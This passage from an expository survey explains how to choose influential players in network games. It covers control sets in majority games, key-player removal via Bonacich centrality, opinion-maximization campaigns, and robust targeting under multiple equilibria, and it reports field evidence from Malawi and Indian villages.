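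If ε is above zero, the search can get from any sufficient control set to any other. In the long run, the probability of finding it at a set S is proportional to ε^|S|, where |S| is the number of players in S. This is because the search makes a given removal with probability 1/n and reverses it with probability ε/n, so the two balance when the smaller set is 1/ε times as probable as the larger one. As ε approaches zero, the probability of finding the search at one of the smallest sufficient sets approaches one.

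In the five-player majority game, every set of two or more players is a sufficient control set. In the long run, the search is at a set of two about 74% of the time with ε = 0.3 and about 90% with ε = 0.1, but a smaller ε also makes it take longer to leave a dead end. The theorem gives no limit on how long the search may need, and because the problem is NP-complete, a short limit that holds for every network is unlikely.

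Como and colleagues tested the search on majority games in random networks of up to 70 players. In some networks, each possible link was present with probability 0.4, and others were sparser. They set ε to 0.3 and ran 100n² steps, or 490,000 for the largest networks. For small networks, they compared the results with an exhaustive search, and the algorithm did well. Durand and colleagues had earlier used a shorter version with 100n steps and ε = 0.2, which came close to their benchmark. For larger networks, that benchmark was a much longer run of the same algorithm, so those results do not show how close it came to the true minimum. In their simulations, the control set grew in proportion to the size of the network.

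Como and colleagues also tested the players with the most links, using a set the same size as the control set their search had found. In the larger networks, holding these players at +1 brought only about 30% of the network to +1, while the control set brought everyone to +1. The gap may exaggerate how bad the choice was, because with fixed thresholds a set that is one player short can look almost useless, as a single forced player does in the five-player game. The comparison does not show how many more well-connected players would have been needed.

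### A field experiment with two kinds of seeds

The best places for seeds depend on whether people need one adopting neighbour or several before they adopt. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this in 200 villages in Malawi. In each village, government advisers trained two farmers in pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody used the method beforehand, and it raised the trained farmers' yields by about 44%.

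The researchers randomly divided the villages into four groups of 50. In one group, the advisers chose the two farmers as they normally would. In two others, the researchers mapped who discussed farming with whom and chose the pair that produced the most adoption in a simulated cascade. They assumed that most farmers needed one informed contact to adopt in one group's simulations, and two in the other's. In the last group, they also assumed that farmers needed two contacts, but used the distance between homes instead of the surveyed network.

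The two assumptions lead to different pairs of farmers. If one contact is enough, a single well-connected farmer will reach the centre of the village, so the second is more useful at the edge. If two are necessary, both farmers should be near the centre and share contacts. Under the two-contact assumption, the less central farmer had about 13 contacts, and about 18% of households were linked to both farmers, compared with about 7 contacts and 6% of households under the one-contact assumption.

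| How the pair was chosen | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Villages with another adopter, year 3 | Share of other farmers adopting, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advisers | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |
| Simulation, one contact needed | 58% | 73% | 8.1% |
| Simulation, two contacts needed | 67% | 85% | 11.1% |
| Distance between homes | 53% | 73% | 8.8% |

Each figure for the last three groups is the advisers' result plus an estimated difference, adjusted for village characteristics. The third-year figures cover 141 villages. Pairs chosen on the two-contact assumption clearly did better than the advisers' pairs at getting adoption started. But their advantage over pairs chosen on the one-contact assumption could be due to chance, with p-values of 0.30 in the second year and 0.24 in the third.

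Better evidence for thresholds above one comes from the villages where no other surveyed farmer adopted. With a threshold of one, the simulations predicted that 85% of the advisers' villages would have at least one other adopter among the surveyed farmers by the second year, twice the actual share. With a threshold of two, they predicted less than half, much closer to the actual share. Data on individual farmers also suggest a threshold above one. In the first year, farmers linked to both trained farmers were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers with no such link, while a link to only one made almost no difference. The evidence on adoption is weaker. In the second year, two links raised it by 3.9 points and one link by 1.2, but the difference between them could be chance.

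Beaman and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations for the success of central pairs are hard to rule out. They explain the thresholds by the effort of learning about a new method, which is worthwhile only if enough informed neighbours can help a farmer judge it. This makes learning a game of strategic complements, but one in which information, rather than adoption, spreads from farmer to farmer. The trained farmers were also not held at +1. They received a gift worth about 8 dollars if they used pit planting in the first year, and only 30% of them did.

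## Games with a single equilibrium: key players and fixed opinions

A two-action game can have several equilibria because players jump from one action to the other at a threshold. When players instead choose an amount, such as how many hours to work or how strongly to express an opinion, their responses can change gradually, and many of these games have only one equilibrium. A singling-out set then does not measure influence, because the analyst knows the equilibrium without observing anyone. Influence is instead measured by how far the equilibrium moves when someone removes a player, changes a player's incentives or holds a player to a fixed action. For some of these interventions, the greedy rule's guarantee holds again, even when the analyst knows everything about the players.

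### Effort and centrality

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, study games in which each player chooses an effort of zero or more. In the simplest version, player i's payoff from effort x_i is

x_i − ½x_i² + a × x_i × (total effort of i's neighbours)

Each unit of effort brings a benefit of 1, but the cost rises with the square of effort. The last term makes effort more rewarding when neighbours exert more, and the positive number a measures how much more. The players could be teenagers who break rules more often when their friends do, or firms that learn from their research partners. Player i's best response is

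x_i = 1 + a × (total effort of i's neighbours)

The neighbours' efforts follow the same rule. Substituting it once gives 1, plus a for each neighbour, plus a² times the total effort of the neighbours' neighbours. Continuing in this way turns equilibrium effort into a count of walks. A walk is a route along the links that may visit the same player more than once, and a walk of k steps counts as a^k:

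b_i = sum over k of a^k × (number of k-step walks that start at i)

This is player i's Bonacich centrality, a version of a measure that Phillip Bonacich proposed in 1987. It is usually written b_i, which no longer means a threshold in this section. In the simplest version of the game, each player's equilibrium effort equals this centrality.

Each extra step multiplies a walk's weight by a and the number of walks by about μ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, so the sum is finite only if a × μ < 1. The value of μ lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours. Among five players who are all linked to one another, μ is 4, so a must be below 0.25. At a = 0.2, each player's effort solves x = 1 + 0.8x, which gives 5. At 0.25 or above, each increase in effort leads to further increases that are at least as large in total, and there is no equilibrium.

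When the condition holds, there is only one equilibrium. If there were two, the difference between a player's efforts in them would equal a times the sum of the neighbours' differences. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself expresses the player's difference through longer and longer walks, whose discounted number shrinks to zero, so the difference must be zero.

### The loss from removing a player

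Suppose three players stand in a line and a is 0.5. If the centre player exerts effort c and each end player exerts effort e, the best responses are c = 1 + e and e = 1 + 0.5c. Solving these gives c = 4 and e = 3, for a total effort of 10.

Removing the centre player leaves the other two with no neighbours, so they exert 1 each and the total falls by 8. Removing an end player leaves a pair who exert 2 each, so the total falls by 6. In both cases, half of the loss is the removed player's own effort, and the other half comes from the remaining players doing less.

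Ballester and colleagues call the player whose removal lowers total effort the most the key player. They show that the loss from removing player i is

b_i² / m_ii

where m_ii is the discounted number of walks that start and end at i, including the walk of zero steps. They call this quantity intercentrality.

The formula follows from counting walks. Total effort is the discounted number of all walks in the network, and removing player i deletes exactly those that visit i. Each of these walks consists of a route to its first arrival at i, followed by a walk that starts from i. If r_i is the discounted number of first-arrival routes, the loss is r_i × b_i. Each walk that ends at i is a first-arrival route followed by a walk from i back to i, so the discounted number of walks ending at i is r_i × m_ii. When links run both ways, this number is also b_i, because reversing a walk that ends at i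 gives a walk that starts from i. So r_i is b_i/m_ii, and the loss is b_i²/m_ii.

On the three-player line, m_ii is 2 for the centre and 1.5 for each end. The formula gives 16/2 = 8 for the centre and 9/1.5 = 6 for each end, the same values we get by removing each player directly. When influence is one-way, one of the two factors b_i becomes the discounted number of walks that end at i.

The key player need not be the most active one. In an example with eleven players, Ballester and colleagues connect two groups of five through player 1. The members of each group are all linked to one another, and player 1 is linked to two members of each group.

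| Player | Links | Centrality, a = 0.1 | Removal loss, a = 0.1 | Centrality, a = 0.2 | Removal loss, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, the bridge | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Group member linked to player 1 | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Other group member | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

At a = 0.2, the four group members linked to player 1 are the most active, but player 1 is the key player. Total effort is 91.67. Removing player 1 leaves two separate groups of five in which everyone exerts an effort of 5, so the total drops to 50. Player 1's own effort accounts for only 8.33 of the 41.67 lost.

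At a = 0.1, long walks count for little, and the key player is one of those with five links. As a approaches zero, only one-step walks matter, and the key player is the one with the most links. An analyst therefore needs a good estimate of a as well as a map of the network. The choice of player may also matter less than the name "key player" implies. At a = 0.2, removing a player at random lowers the total by 36.27 on average, and removing the key player lowers it by only 15% more than that.

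### Removing a group

The key group of size k is the set of k players whose removal lowers total effort the most. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2009) extended their analysis to such groups in *Delinquent Networks*. They showed that finding the key group is NP-hard and gave a greedy algorithm for it, as Hiller (2020) recounts in *Targeting in Adaptive Networks*.

A player without neighbours exerts effort 1, and a link between two players raises both their efforts above 1. Removing k of n players therefore reduces total effort to n − k exactly when every link has at least one end among the removed players. Deciding whether some k players cover every link is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, so finding the k players whose removal reduces total effort the most is NP-hard.

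The greedy rule still does well, because the walk count extends directly from one player to a set. Removing the set S deletes every walk that visits at least one of its members:

loss(S) = discounted number of walks that visit S

This is a coverage function in which the items are walks, each weighted by its discount. There are infinitely many walks, but their total weight is finite, so the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the largest possible loss. On the three-player line, removing one end player lowers the total by 6, and then removing the other lowers it by only 3 more, because many walks visit both.

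The eleven-player network shows how the greedy rule can miss the best group. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2004) calculated the loss from removing every kind of pair at a = 0.2 in *Who's Who in Crime Networks. Wanted the Key Player*. The greedy rule removes player 1 and then any other player, for a loss of 56.66. Removing player 1 separates the two groups, so the second removal affects only one of them. The best pair is one member from each group, both linked to player 1, and removing them gives a loss of 67.22. Ballester and colleagues describe the greedy pair as far from optimal. Its loss is 84% of the best pair's, compared with the 75% guaranteed for two picks.

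Temurshoev (2008), in *Who's who in networks. Wanted*, gives a formula for the loss from removing any group, so an analyst does not need to recompute the equilibrium for each one. For players i and j with two-way links, it is

(m_jj b_i² + m_ii b_j² − 2 m_ij b_i b_j) / (m_ii m_jj − m_ij²)

where m_ij is the discounted number of walks from i to j. For the two ends of the line, m_ij is 0.5 and the formula gives (13.5 + 13.5 − 9)/2 = 9, as before.

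Temurshoev's example is a covert network of 18 players in three tightly linked groups of six, with few links between the groups and a = 0.1. Players 4 and 13 have the largest individual losses, 4.282 and 4.269, but the key pair is players 4 and 11, even though player 11's individual loss is only 4.152. Players 4 and 11 overlap less than players 4 and 13. Removing 4 and 13 together causes a loss of 8.297, which is 0.254 less than the sum of their individual losses, whereas for 4 and 11 the shortfall is only 0.127. Temurshoev concludes that members of a key group tend to be linked to different people.

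Replacing player 13 improves the result by only about 0.1%. For groups of four, the key group does 3% better than the four players with the largest individual losses. The greedy rule would find the key group at every size from one to four here, because each key group contains the next smaller one. As Temurshoev points out, this nesting is a coincidence, and it fails in the eleven-player network.

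### Competition and negative links

Ballester and colleagues' full model also allows for competition among all players. Criminals may learn from their associates, for example, while everyone competes for the same loot. Suppose that each unit of total effort lowers every player's incentive by γ. If B is the sum of all players' centralities, total effort becomes

B / (1 + γB)

instead of B. A smaller B still means less effort, so the key player and the key group stay the same. This kind of negative influence does no harm to the choice of targets, because it affects everyone equally and leaves the walks in the network unchanged.

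But competition among players can make removal much less effective. The 2004 crime model has γ = 1. In the eleven-player network, removing player 1 lowers B from 91.67 to 50 but total crime only from 0.791 to 0.784, a drop of less than 1%. The remaining players have fewer associates to learn from, but they also face less competition.

Competition also means that the greedy guarantee doesn't cover the reduction in crime, which is what the police care about. It covers only the reduction in B. The reduction in crime is not submodular, because B has to fall a long way before crime responds much, so a later removal can reduce crime more than an earlier one. In the same network, the greedy pair lowers crime by 0.0136 and the best pair by 0.0228. The greedy pair achieves 84% of the best reduction in B but only 60% of the best reduction in crime. If the reduction in crime were submodular, two greedy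 picks would guarantee at least 75%.

This argument fails when some links have negative influence. A walk's weight is the product of the influences along it, so a walk with an odd number of negative links has negative weight, and the loss from removing players is no longer a coverage function. Suppose two players discourage each other, with a = −0.5. Each exerts effort 2/3, for a total of 4/3. Removing one player lets the other's effort rise to 1, so the total falls by only 1/3. Removing the other as well lowers it by 1. The second removal reduces the total by three times as much as the first, so the loss is not submodular.

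If negative influence runs in one direction, removing a player can even raise total effort. Suppose a bully exerts 1 whatever the others do, and this reduces the effort of each of four classmates from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Total effort is 3 with the bully and 4 without. The loss function is then neither monotone nor submodular.

### Using the key player in practice

Ballester and colleagues cite a 2001 study of delinquency by the sociologist Dana Haynie, who used a survey to map friendships among American adolescents in 134 schools. Bonacich centrality accounted for 21% of the observed differences in how closely adolescents' delinquency was associated with that of their peers, after allowing for other individual characteristics. This fits the part of the model in which central players are more exposed to their friends' behaviour. But young people also choose friends who resemble them, so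 the association cannot show that anyone's delinquency would fall if a friend left.

The key-player prediction is about that change, so a more direct test would compare the delinquency of the remaining friends before and after someone leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a parent's new job. The test would also need to separate learning among friends from competition among everyone. For firms with research agreements, Hiller cites 2019 estimates by König and colleagues in which the influence between partners is stronger than the general competition, though both are positive.

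The prediction also assumes that the remaining players keep the same links. In Hiller's model, pairs of players can form new links, and individuals can drop links, after a removal. When general competition is weak, nobody forms a new link, and removing the most central players works best. When competition is strong, removing some players makes effort more attractive to those who remain, and new links between them may become worthwhile. In some such networks, the best target is the least central player. In a star, a planner allowed to remove two players can do better by removing only the centre. Choosing targets as if the links were fixed can even lead to more crime than removing nobody.

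Players may also leave the activity altogether. In the 2004 crime model, Ballester and colleagues let each person choose between crime and a job before choosing how much effort to put into crime. This choice can bring back several equilibria, so they compared the highest level of crime that could follow each removal. In the eleven-player network, with a = 0.2 and a wage of 0.001, removing player 1 leaves crime at 0.7843, compared with 0.7847 after removing a group member linked to player 1. When the wage is 0.003, removing the group member is better and leaves crime at 0.7785, because that person's four associates in the same group then find crime less rewarding than a job and leave too.

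### Changing incentives instead

Removing a player is the same as holding that player's effort at zero. An analyst who wants to increase effort can intervene in other ways, and the best target may depend on the intervention. The table compares three interventions on the line with a = 0.5 and no general competition.

| Intervention on one player | Effect on the total if at an end | Effect on the total if in the centre |
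|---|---|---|
| Remove the player | −6 | −8 |
| Hold the player one unit above equilibrium effort | +2 | +2 |
| Raise the player's benefit per unit of effort from 1 to 2 | +3 | +4 |

Holding a player's effort one unit higher adds b_i/m_ii to total effort, and this ratio happens to be 2 for every player here. Raising a player's benefit per unit of effort adds b_i, because the player works harder, the neighbours follow, and the player then responds to them. The centre is the best target for removal or a subsidy, but it makes no difference whose effort the analyst holds higher.

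Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020) consider a planner who spreads a limited budget over all the players' incentives instead of choosing a few players. As Hiller recounts, they identify the targets by splitting changes in incentives into principal components, which are patterns across players that depend on the network. In the game above, the network multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor. On the three-player line, if the planner raises everyone's incentive, with the centre's rising about 1.4 times as much as each end's, each player's effort rises by 3.4 times as much as their incentive. If the planner raises the ends' incentives and lowers the centre's in the same proportion, the factor is only 0.6. With strategic substitutes the order reverses, so moving neighbours' incentives in opposite directions has the larger effect. Because the planner can adjust every incentive by any amount, they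 don't need to search through groups of players.

### Opinions as a game

A similar count of walks works for opinions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, person i has a fixed internal opinion s_i between 0 and 1, and chooses an expressed opinion z_i, where 1 is the most favourable. Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013), in *Opinion maximization in social networks*, treat the model as a game in which each person wants to keep the following cost low:

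(s_i − z_i)² + sum over neighbours j of w_ij (z_i − z_j)²

People dislike both departing from what they really think and disagreeing with their neighbours. The weight w_ij, which is zero or positive, measures how much i cares about agreeing with j. The best response is a weighted average:

z_i = (s_i + sum over j of w_ij z_j) / (1 + W_i)

where W_i is the sum of i's weights. There is only one equilibrium. If there were two, consider the person whose expressed opinion differs most between them. That difference would be at most W_i/(1 + W_i) times the largest difference among the neighbours, so it could not be the largest unless it were zero.

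Each equilibrium opinion is also an average over random walks. Consider z_i, the opinion of person i, and a walk that starts at i. At each person it reaches, including i, the walk stops with probability 1/(1 + W), where W is that person's total weight, and returns that person's internal opinion. Otherwise it moves to a neighbour, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. The expected value returned by the walk satisfies the same equation as z_i, so the two are equal. The walks are only a way of calculating the equilibrium, and nobody in the model behaves randomly.

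### Choosing whose opinion to fix

Gionis and colleagues ask which k people a campaign should persuade to express opinion 1, and keep expressing it, to maximize the total expressed opinion. In a simple example, three people are connected in a line, every weight is 1, and every internal opinion is 0.

| Fixed at 1 | Opinions along the line | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 2 |
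| One end | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Centre and one end | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both ends | 1, 0.67, 1 | 2.67 |

The greedy rule fixes the centre and then an end, for a total of 2.5. Fixing both ends would be slightly better. Fixing a person adds less when more people are already fixed. An end person adds 1.6 if nobody else is fixed, 1.07 if the other end is fixed, and 0.5 if the centre is fixed.

To see why this always happens, draw each person's random walk in advance, without fixing anyone's opinion. Now fix the set T at 1. If a walk visits T before it stops, it returns 1. If not, it returns the same internal opinion s_end as before. Fixing T therefore adds 1 − s_end for each walk that visits T, and nothing for the others:

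total opinion with T fixed = total with nobody fixed + expected sum of (1 − s_end) over the walks that visit T

The added part is a coverage function with nonnegative weights, because no internal opinion is above 1. The greedy rule therefore gains at least 1 − 1/e of the largest possible increase. Random walks lead to a coverage function here in the same way that live links do in the cascade models.

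Gionis and colleagues prove the property by calculating the gain from fixing one more person j. The gain is the distance from j's current opinion to 1, multiplied by the expected number of walks that reach j before stopping or meeting someone already fixed, when one walk starts from each person. Neither factor can rise as the campaign fixes more people. Fixing the person at the other end of the line gives a gain of 0.8 × 4/3, the 1.07 above.

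In two-action games of strategic complements, the guarantee depended on the analyst not knowing the thresholds. Here it holds even if the analyst knows every weight and internal opinion, because players respond a little to any small push instead of waiting until enough neighbours have changed their minds.

Finding the best set is still NP-hard. Suppose that every internal opinion is 0, every weight is 1 and everyone has d neighbours. A person who isn't fixed can reach an opinion of at most d/(d + 1), and only if all their neighbours are fixed. The k fixed people can bring everyone else to this level exactly when every link has at least one fixed person on it, and finding k such people is the vertex cover problem again.

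### Tests of opinion campaigns

Gionis and colleagues tested the greedy rule on small networks with randomly drawn internal opinions, including the friendships among 34 members of a karate club and the associations among 62 dolphins. The greedy rule did best, but choosing the people with the most links came close. The greedy rule tended to pick well-connected people with low internal opinions, and people whose neighbours had low opinions.

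It was too slow for their large networks, because it had to compute an equilibrium for almost every person at every pick, and each equilibrium took about 50 to 100 rounds of averaging. For these networks they compared faster rules on an imaginary campaign to promote data mining among computer scientists. Each scientist's internal opinion was the share of eight keywords, such as "clustering" and "graph", that appeared among the terms attached to their papers.

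In a network of 45,329 authors from the bookmarking site BibSonomy, the best rule used a random walk that favours people with many links and low internal opinions. In a network of 635,585 authors from the DBLP bibliography, that rule did no better than choosing the authors with the most links, because those authors also tended to have low internal opinions. Choosing only by lowest opinion did very poorly in both networks. These comparisons show which rules work well within the model, but not whether real researchers average their opinions this way or whether a campaign could get anyone to keep expressing an opinion of 1.

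Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, use a more realistic process in which people post at random times, their posts reflect their opinions only roughly, and they may become less open to new posts over time. Hunter and Zaman prove that expected opinions still settle at an equilibrium that does not depend on how quickly each person becomes stubborn, provided nobody stops listening too soon. A person who averages all the posts seen so far meets this condition.

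Their campaign adds a new account that never changes its opinion and chooses which people the account reaches. The average opinion is again monotone and submodular in the set of people reached. On Twitter networks with tens of thousands of users, the greedy rule did better than several common alternatives, and targeting a small number of people noticeably shifted the model's predicted equilibrium opinions.

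### Goals that change the problem

A campaign might instead try to change what people really think. If it raises internal opinions to 1 and leaves everyone free to choose what to express, the problem becomes easy. Gionis and colleagues show that when links are equally strong in both directions, the total expressed opinion equals the total internal opinion. Each link pulls two people towards each other by equal amounts, so the pulls cancel in the total. On the line, raising any one person's internal opinion from 0 to 1 raises the total by exactly 1, whether that person is in the centre or at an end. The best targets are therefore the k people with the lowest internal opinions, wherever they are in the network. Adding links doesn't change the total either.

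Some other goals do not have diminishing returns. Hunter and Zaman also consider the number of people whose opinion is above a given level, which matters if opinions lead to votes. This goal reintroduces a threshold, even though opinions still respond gradually. Suppose a person on the line votes yes if their expressed opinion is above 0.6. Fixing one end gives one yes vote, because the centre is only at 0.4. Fixing the other end as well raises the centre to 0.67 and gives three yes votes. The second person adds twice as many votes as the first, so the vote count is not submodular, even though the total opinion is.

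Reducing polarisation is another possible goal. *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey by Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), treats polarisation and disagreement as alternatives to the usual aim of spreading an opinion. One way to measure polarisation is to add up the squared distances between people's opinions and the average. Suppose five people ignore one another, one with opinion 1 and four with opinion 0. Polarisation is 0.8. If a campaign converts the four to opinion 1 one at a time, polarisation rises to 1.2, stays there, returns to 0.8 and finally drops to 0. A greedy rule that looks only one step ahead would reject the first conversion because it raises polarisation.

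A campaign could also try to make people more open to others' opinions, without telling them what to think. Suppose Ann listens only to a broadcaster whose opinion is 1, and Ben listens only to Ann. At first, both are completely stubborn, with opinions fixed at 0. Making only Ben open-minded changes nothing, because he copies Ann's 0. If Ann is already open-minded, the same change moves Ben from 0 to 1. Making Ben open-minded therefore raises the total opinion more when Ann is already open-minded, so the total is not submodular in the set of people the campaign makes open-minded.

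Fixing Ann's opinion at 1 adds a place where random walks stop, and the analyst can draw the walks before deciding whom to fix. Making Ann open-minded removes a stopping place, so a walk from Ben can continue through her to the broadcaster. This happens only if Ben is open-minded too, so changing just one of them doesn't let the walk reach the broadcaster.

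## Choosing players when several equilibria remain possible

Persuading a few players does not always settle what the others will do. In the five-player majority game, holding two players at +1 leaves the other three with two equilibria, all −1 and all +1. A planner who can persuade only two players cannot predict the result without assuming which equilibrium the group will reach.

A cautious planner can assume that the group settles on the equilibrium with the fewest adopters. Two other approaches select an equilibrium by assuming either that players are slightly uncertain about payoffs or that they occasionally make mistakes. The assumption affects how much the planner must spend and which players should receive the money.

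### Planning for the worst equilibrium

Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, develops the cautious approach for games of strategic complements. The planner can treat a limited number of players, for example by inviting them to an information meeting. Treatment makes adoption more attractive, but treated players are still free to refuse. Players also have private reasons for or against adopting, which nobody else can see, so they respond to how likely their neighbours are to adopt. If σ_i is the probability that player i adopts, an equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies

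σ_i = F(α_i + sum over j of β_ij σ_j)

for every player. The number α_i measures how attractive adoption is to player i before counting any adopting neighbours, and it depends on who receives treatment. The number β_ij, which is never negative, is the extra attraction if player j adopts. The function F turns the total into a probability. In his application, Wang uses the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

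Strong influence between players can produce several solutions. Suppose everyone in a village is alike, and each player's β_ij add up to 8.

| α for every player | Adoption in the least equilibrium | Adoption in the greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 98% |
| −3 | 10% | 99% |
| −2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

As in games with known thresholds, repeated updating finds the least equilibrium if every probability starts at 0, and the greatest if they all start at 1. Wang proves that these two equilibria give the exact lower and upper limits on total adoption, so there is no need to find other equilibria. This would fail without strategic complements. For example, if exactly one of two players adopts in each equilibrium, and it could be either, then each player's lowest probability is 0, but no equilibrium has zero adopters.

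The planner aims to maximize adoption in the least equilibrium. Wang uses the greedy rule, recalculating the least equilibrium for each candidate in every round. Wang considers the cautious assumption realistic where not adopting is the default, because play in games of complements then tends to converge to the least equilibrium.

### How much the greedy guarantee promises

The 63% guarantee does not apply here. In the example above, raising α from −4 to −3 adds 8 percentage points to the lowest adoption rate, and raising it again to −2 adds about 90, so returns can increase. Wang instead uses a 2017 theorem by Bian and colleagues for objectives without diminishing returns. It guarantees that adoption under the greedy choice is at least

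(1/ξ) × (1 − e^(−ξγ))

times the highest adoption possible with the same number of treatments, where both are measured in the least equilibrium.

The submodularity ratio γ is the largest number such that the gains from treating players separately always add up to at least γ times the gain from treating them together. It equals 1 if the objective has diminishing returns, and it is close to 0 if treating some players together gains far more than treating them separately. The curvature ξ measures how much the gain from treating a player can shrink as the planner treats others. That gain is always at least 1 − ξ times its earlier value, so ξ is 0 if gains never shrink.

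With ξ equal to 1, the formula gives a guarantee of the familiar 63% when γ is 1, 39% when γ is 0.5, and less than 10% when γ is 0.1. The bound is informative only if γ is well above zero.

Wang proves that both numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1 when treatment and influence have positive effects, so the guarantee is never zero. But the proof's lower limit on γ becomes very small in large populations. This limit is the smallest gain that one treatment could produce divided by the largest. The smallest gain might be a change in only one of N players, or about 1/N of the population, while the largest could come from a treatment that tips a large share of the population, so the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. An analyst would have to show that γ is larger in the network at hand. Wang notes that this is possible but gives no values for the villages he studies.

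The full 63% guarantee holds again if F has diminishing returns over the whole relevant range and treating two neighbours has no additional joint effect. Each step of the calculation that starts from 0 then preserves diminishing returns, so the least equilibrium has them too. The logistic curve has diminishing returns only for players who are already more likely than not to adopt. Below 50%, each additional push has a larger effect than the one before.

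The planner also has to estimate the payoffs from the recorded choices and treatments of an earlier sample of n people. Wang proves an upper bound on the expected loss from estimation error that shrinks in proportion to log(n)/√n. Increasing the sample from 100 people to 10,000 cuts this bound to a fifth, but it does not reduce the loss from choosing greedily.

### Microfinance in Indian villages

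Wang applied the method to data that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2013 on a microfinance programme in 43 villages in Karnataka, India. The lender, Bharatha Swamukti Samsthe, had invited teachers, shopkeepers, leaders of self-help groups and other prominent people to meetings about its loans. Each village had between 107 and 341 households, of which the lender informed between 10 and 51.

Wang estimated the payoffs separately for each village and found strategic complements in 16 of the 43. For these 16, the greedy algorithm chose as many households as the lender had informed. In the least equilibrium, predicted take-up is between 20% and 270% higher under the greedy choice than under the lender's, with an average gain of 116%. It rises from 4% to 13% in the village with the largest gain and from 24% to 28% in the village with the smallest. In every village, the lowest prediction for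 the greedy choice is above the highest prediction for the lender's choice.

These gains are model predictions, and nobody has tested the greedy choice in a field trial. Wang estimates each village's payoffs, treats the estimates as correct, and uses them both to choose the households and to predict the result. This tends to overstate the gains, because the algorithm is more likely to pick households whose effects are overestimated. The lender also invited mostly prominent people, so the data provide limited evidence on how other households would respond to an invitation. In one village, the model predicts take-up of 48% under the lender's choice, but actual take-up was 19%.

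Uncertainty about the equilibrium accounts for little of the predicted gain. Under the lender's choice, only four of the 16 villages have more than one equilibrium, and the gap between the lowest and highest take-up is at most 6 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from choosing households that respond more strongly or have more effect on their neighbours. The model predicts about the same take-up whether the lender chooses households or they are chosen at random. Wang suggests that well-connected households may have other sources of credit and so need these loans less.

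The latest public version of the paper is from November 2024, and Wang's CV, updated in January (Wang, 2026), still lists it as a working paper.

### Letting slight uncertainty select the equilibrium

Planning for the worst case can be expensive. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) considers a planner who can afford only small subsidies and wants to make successful coordination more likely. It begins with two players who decide whether to invest in a project that succeeds only if both invest.

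Suppose player 1 pays 8 to invest and receives 10 if the project succeeds, while player 2 pays 6 and receives 15. Both players investing is an equilibrium, and so is neither investing. To rule out the equilibrium in which neither invests, a planner has to make one player willing to invest alone. The cheapest way is to cover player 2's whole cost of 6, after which player 1 will invest too.

Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in 1993, which yield a prediction without ruling out the second equilibrium in this way. Suppose costs depend on economic conditions, which each player observes with a small private error. Investing is worthwhile even alone when conditions are extremely good, and never worthwhile when they are extremely bad. In between, each player invests if their signal is above some cutoff.

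A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so the probability that the other player invests must equal the first player's cost divided by their benefit. For player 1, this is the probability that player 2's signal exceeds player 1's by more than the difference between their cutoffs. For player 2, it is the probability that it exceeds player 1's by less than that difference. If the players know nothing else about conditions, the two probabilities add up to 1. As the errors shrink, the cutoffs move together, and both players switch to investing at the point where

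c_1/b_1 + c_2/b_2 = 1

where c_i is player i's cost and b_i the benefit. If the sum is lower, both invest, and if it is higher, neither does.

In the example, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so neither player invests. Lowering it to 1 takes a subsidy of 2 for player 1 or 3 for player 2. Player 1 is cheaper to target because player 1 has less to gain from the project, so the same subsidy is a larger share of that benefit. The cautious planner would pay 6 to player 2, whereas a planner who relies on the global game would pay just over 2 to player 1.

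With many players, the project succeeds if those who invest have enough combined influence. The same reasoning then applies on average. If the players at their cutoffs estimated how much of the total influence would support the project, their estimates, weighted by influence, would average out to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the limit of tiny errors, the group invests if the share of influence that the project needs is at most

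1 − (average of c_i/b_i, weighted by influence)

A unit of subsidy to a player with influence w_i raises this limit in proportion to w_i/b_i. The best targets have a large effect on others but depend little on them. A player's cost of investing does not affect the ranking.

Sákovics and Steiner point to shopping malls, where department stores often receive large rent discounts. These stores attract customers for the other shops, but their own sales per square foot are similar in malls of different sizes, which suggests they depend little on their neighbours. The discounts fit the theory, though they could also reflect the bargaining power of large tenants.

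Laboratory experiments give the approach some support. Sákovics and Steiner cite them as ample evidence that people tend to coordinate as this two-player condition predicts. But the approach depends on people having private information. If players share the same signal, such as a public forecast, there can again be several equilibria.

### Key players in coordination networks

In a network, influence and dependence often go together, because a player with many two-way links affects many neighbours and also relies on them. Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, use a global game to work out what this means for choosing players. Player i's payoff from adopting a technology is

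v_i + θ + φ × (number of neighbours who adopt)

and not adopting pays zero. The number v_i is the technology's own value to player i, φ is the value of each adopting neighbour, and θ is a common value that players observe with tiny private errors. Each player adopts if their signal of θ is above a cutoff.

The players fall into groups called coordination sets, whose members adopt together. For any link within a set, the two players' probabilities that the other adopts again add up to 1 when both are at their cutoffs. Adding up the members' payoffs at the point of indifference therefore counts each of these links exactly once. For a set of s players, the cutoff is

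θ* = −(sum of the members' v_i + φL)/s

where L is the number of links inside the set plus the number of links to players who adopt at lower values of θ.

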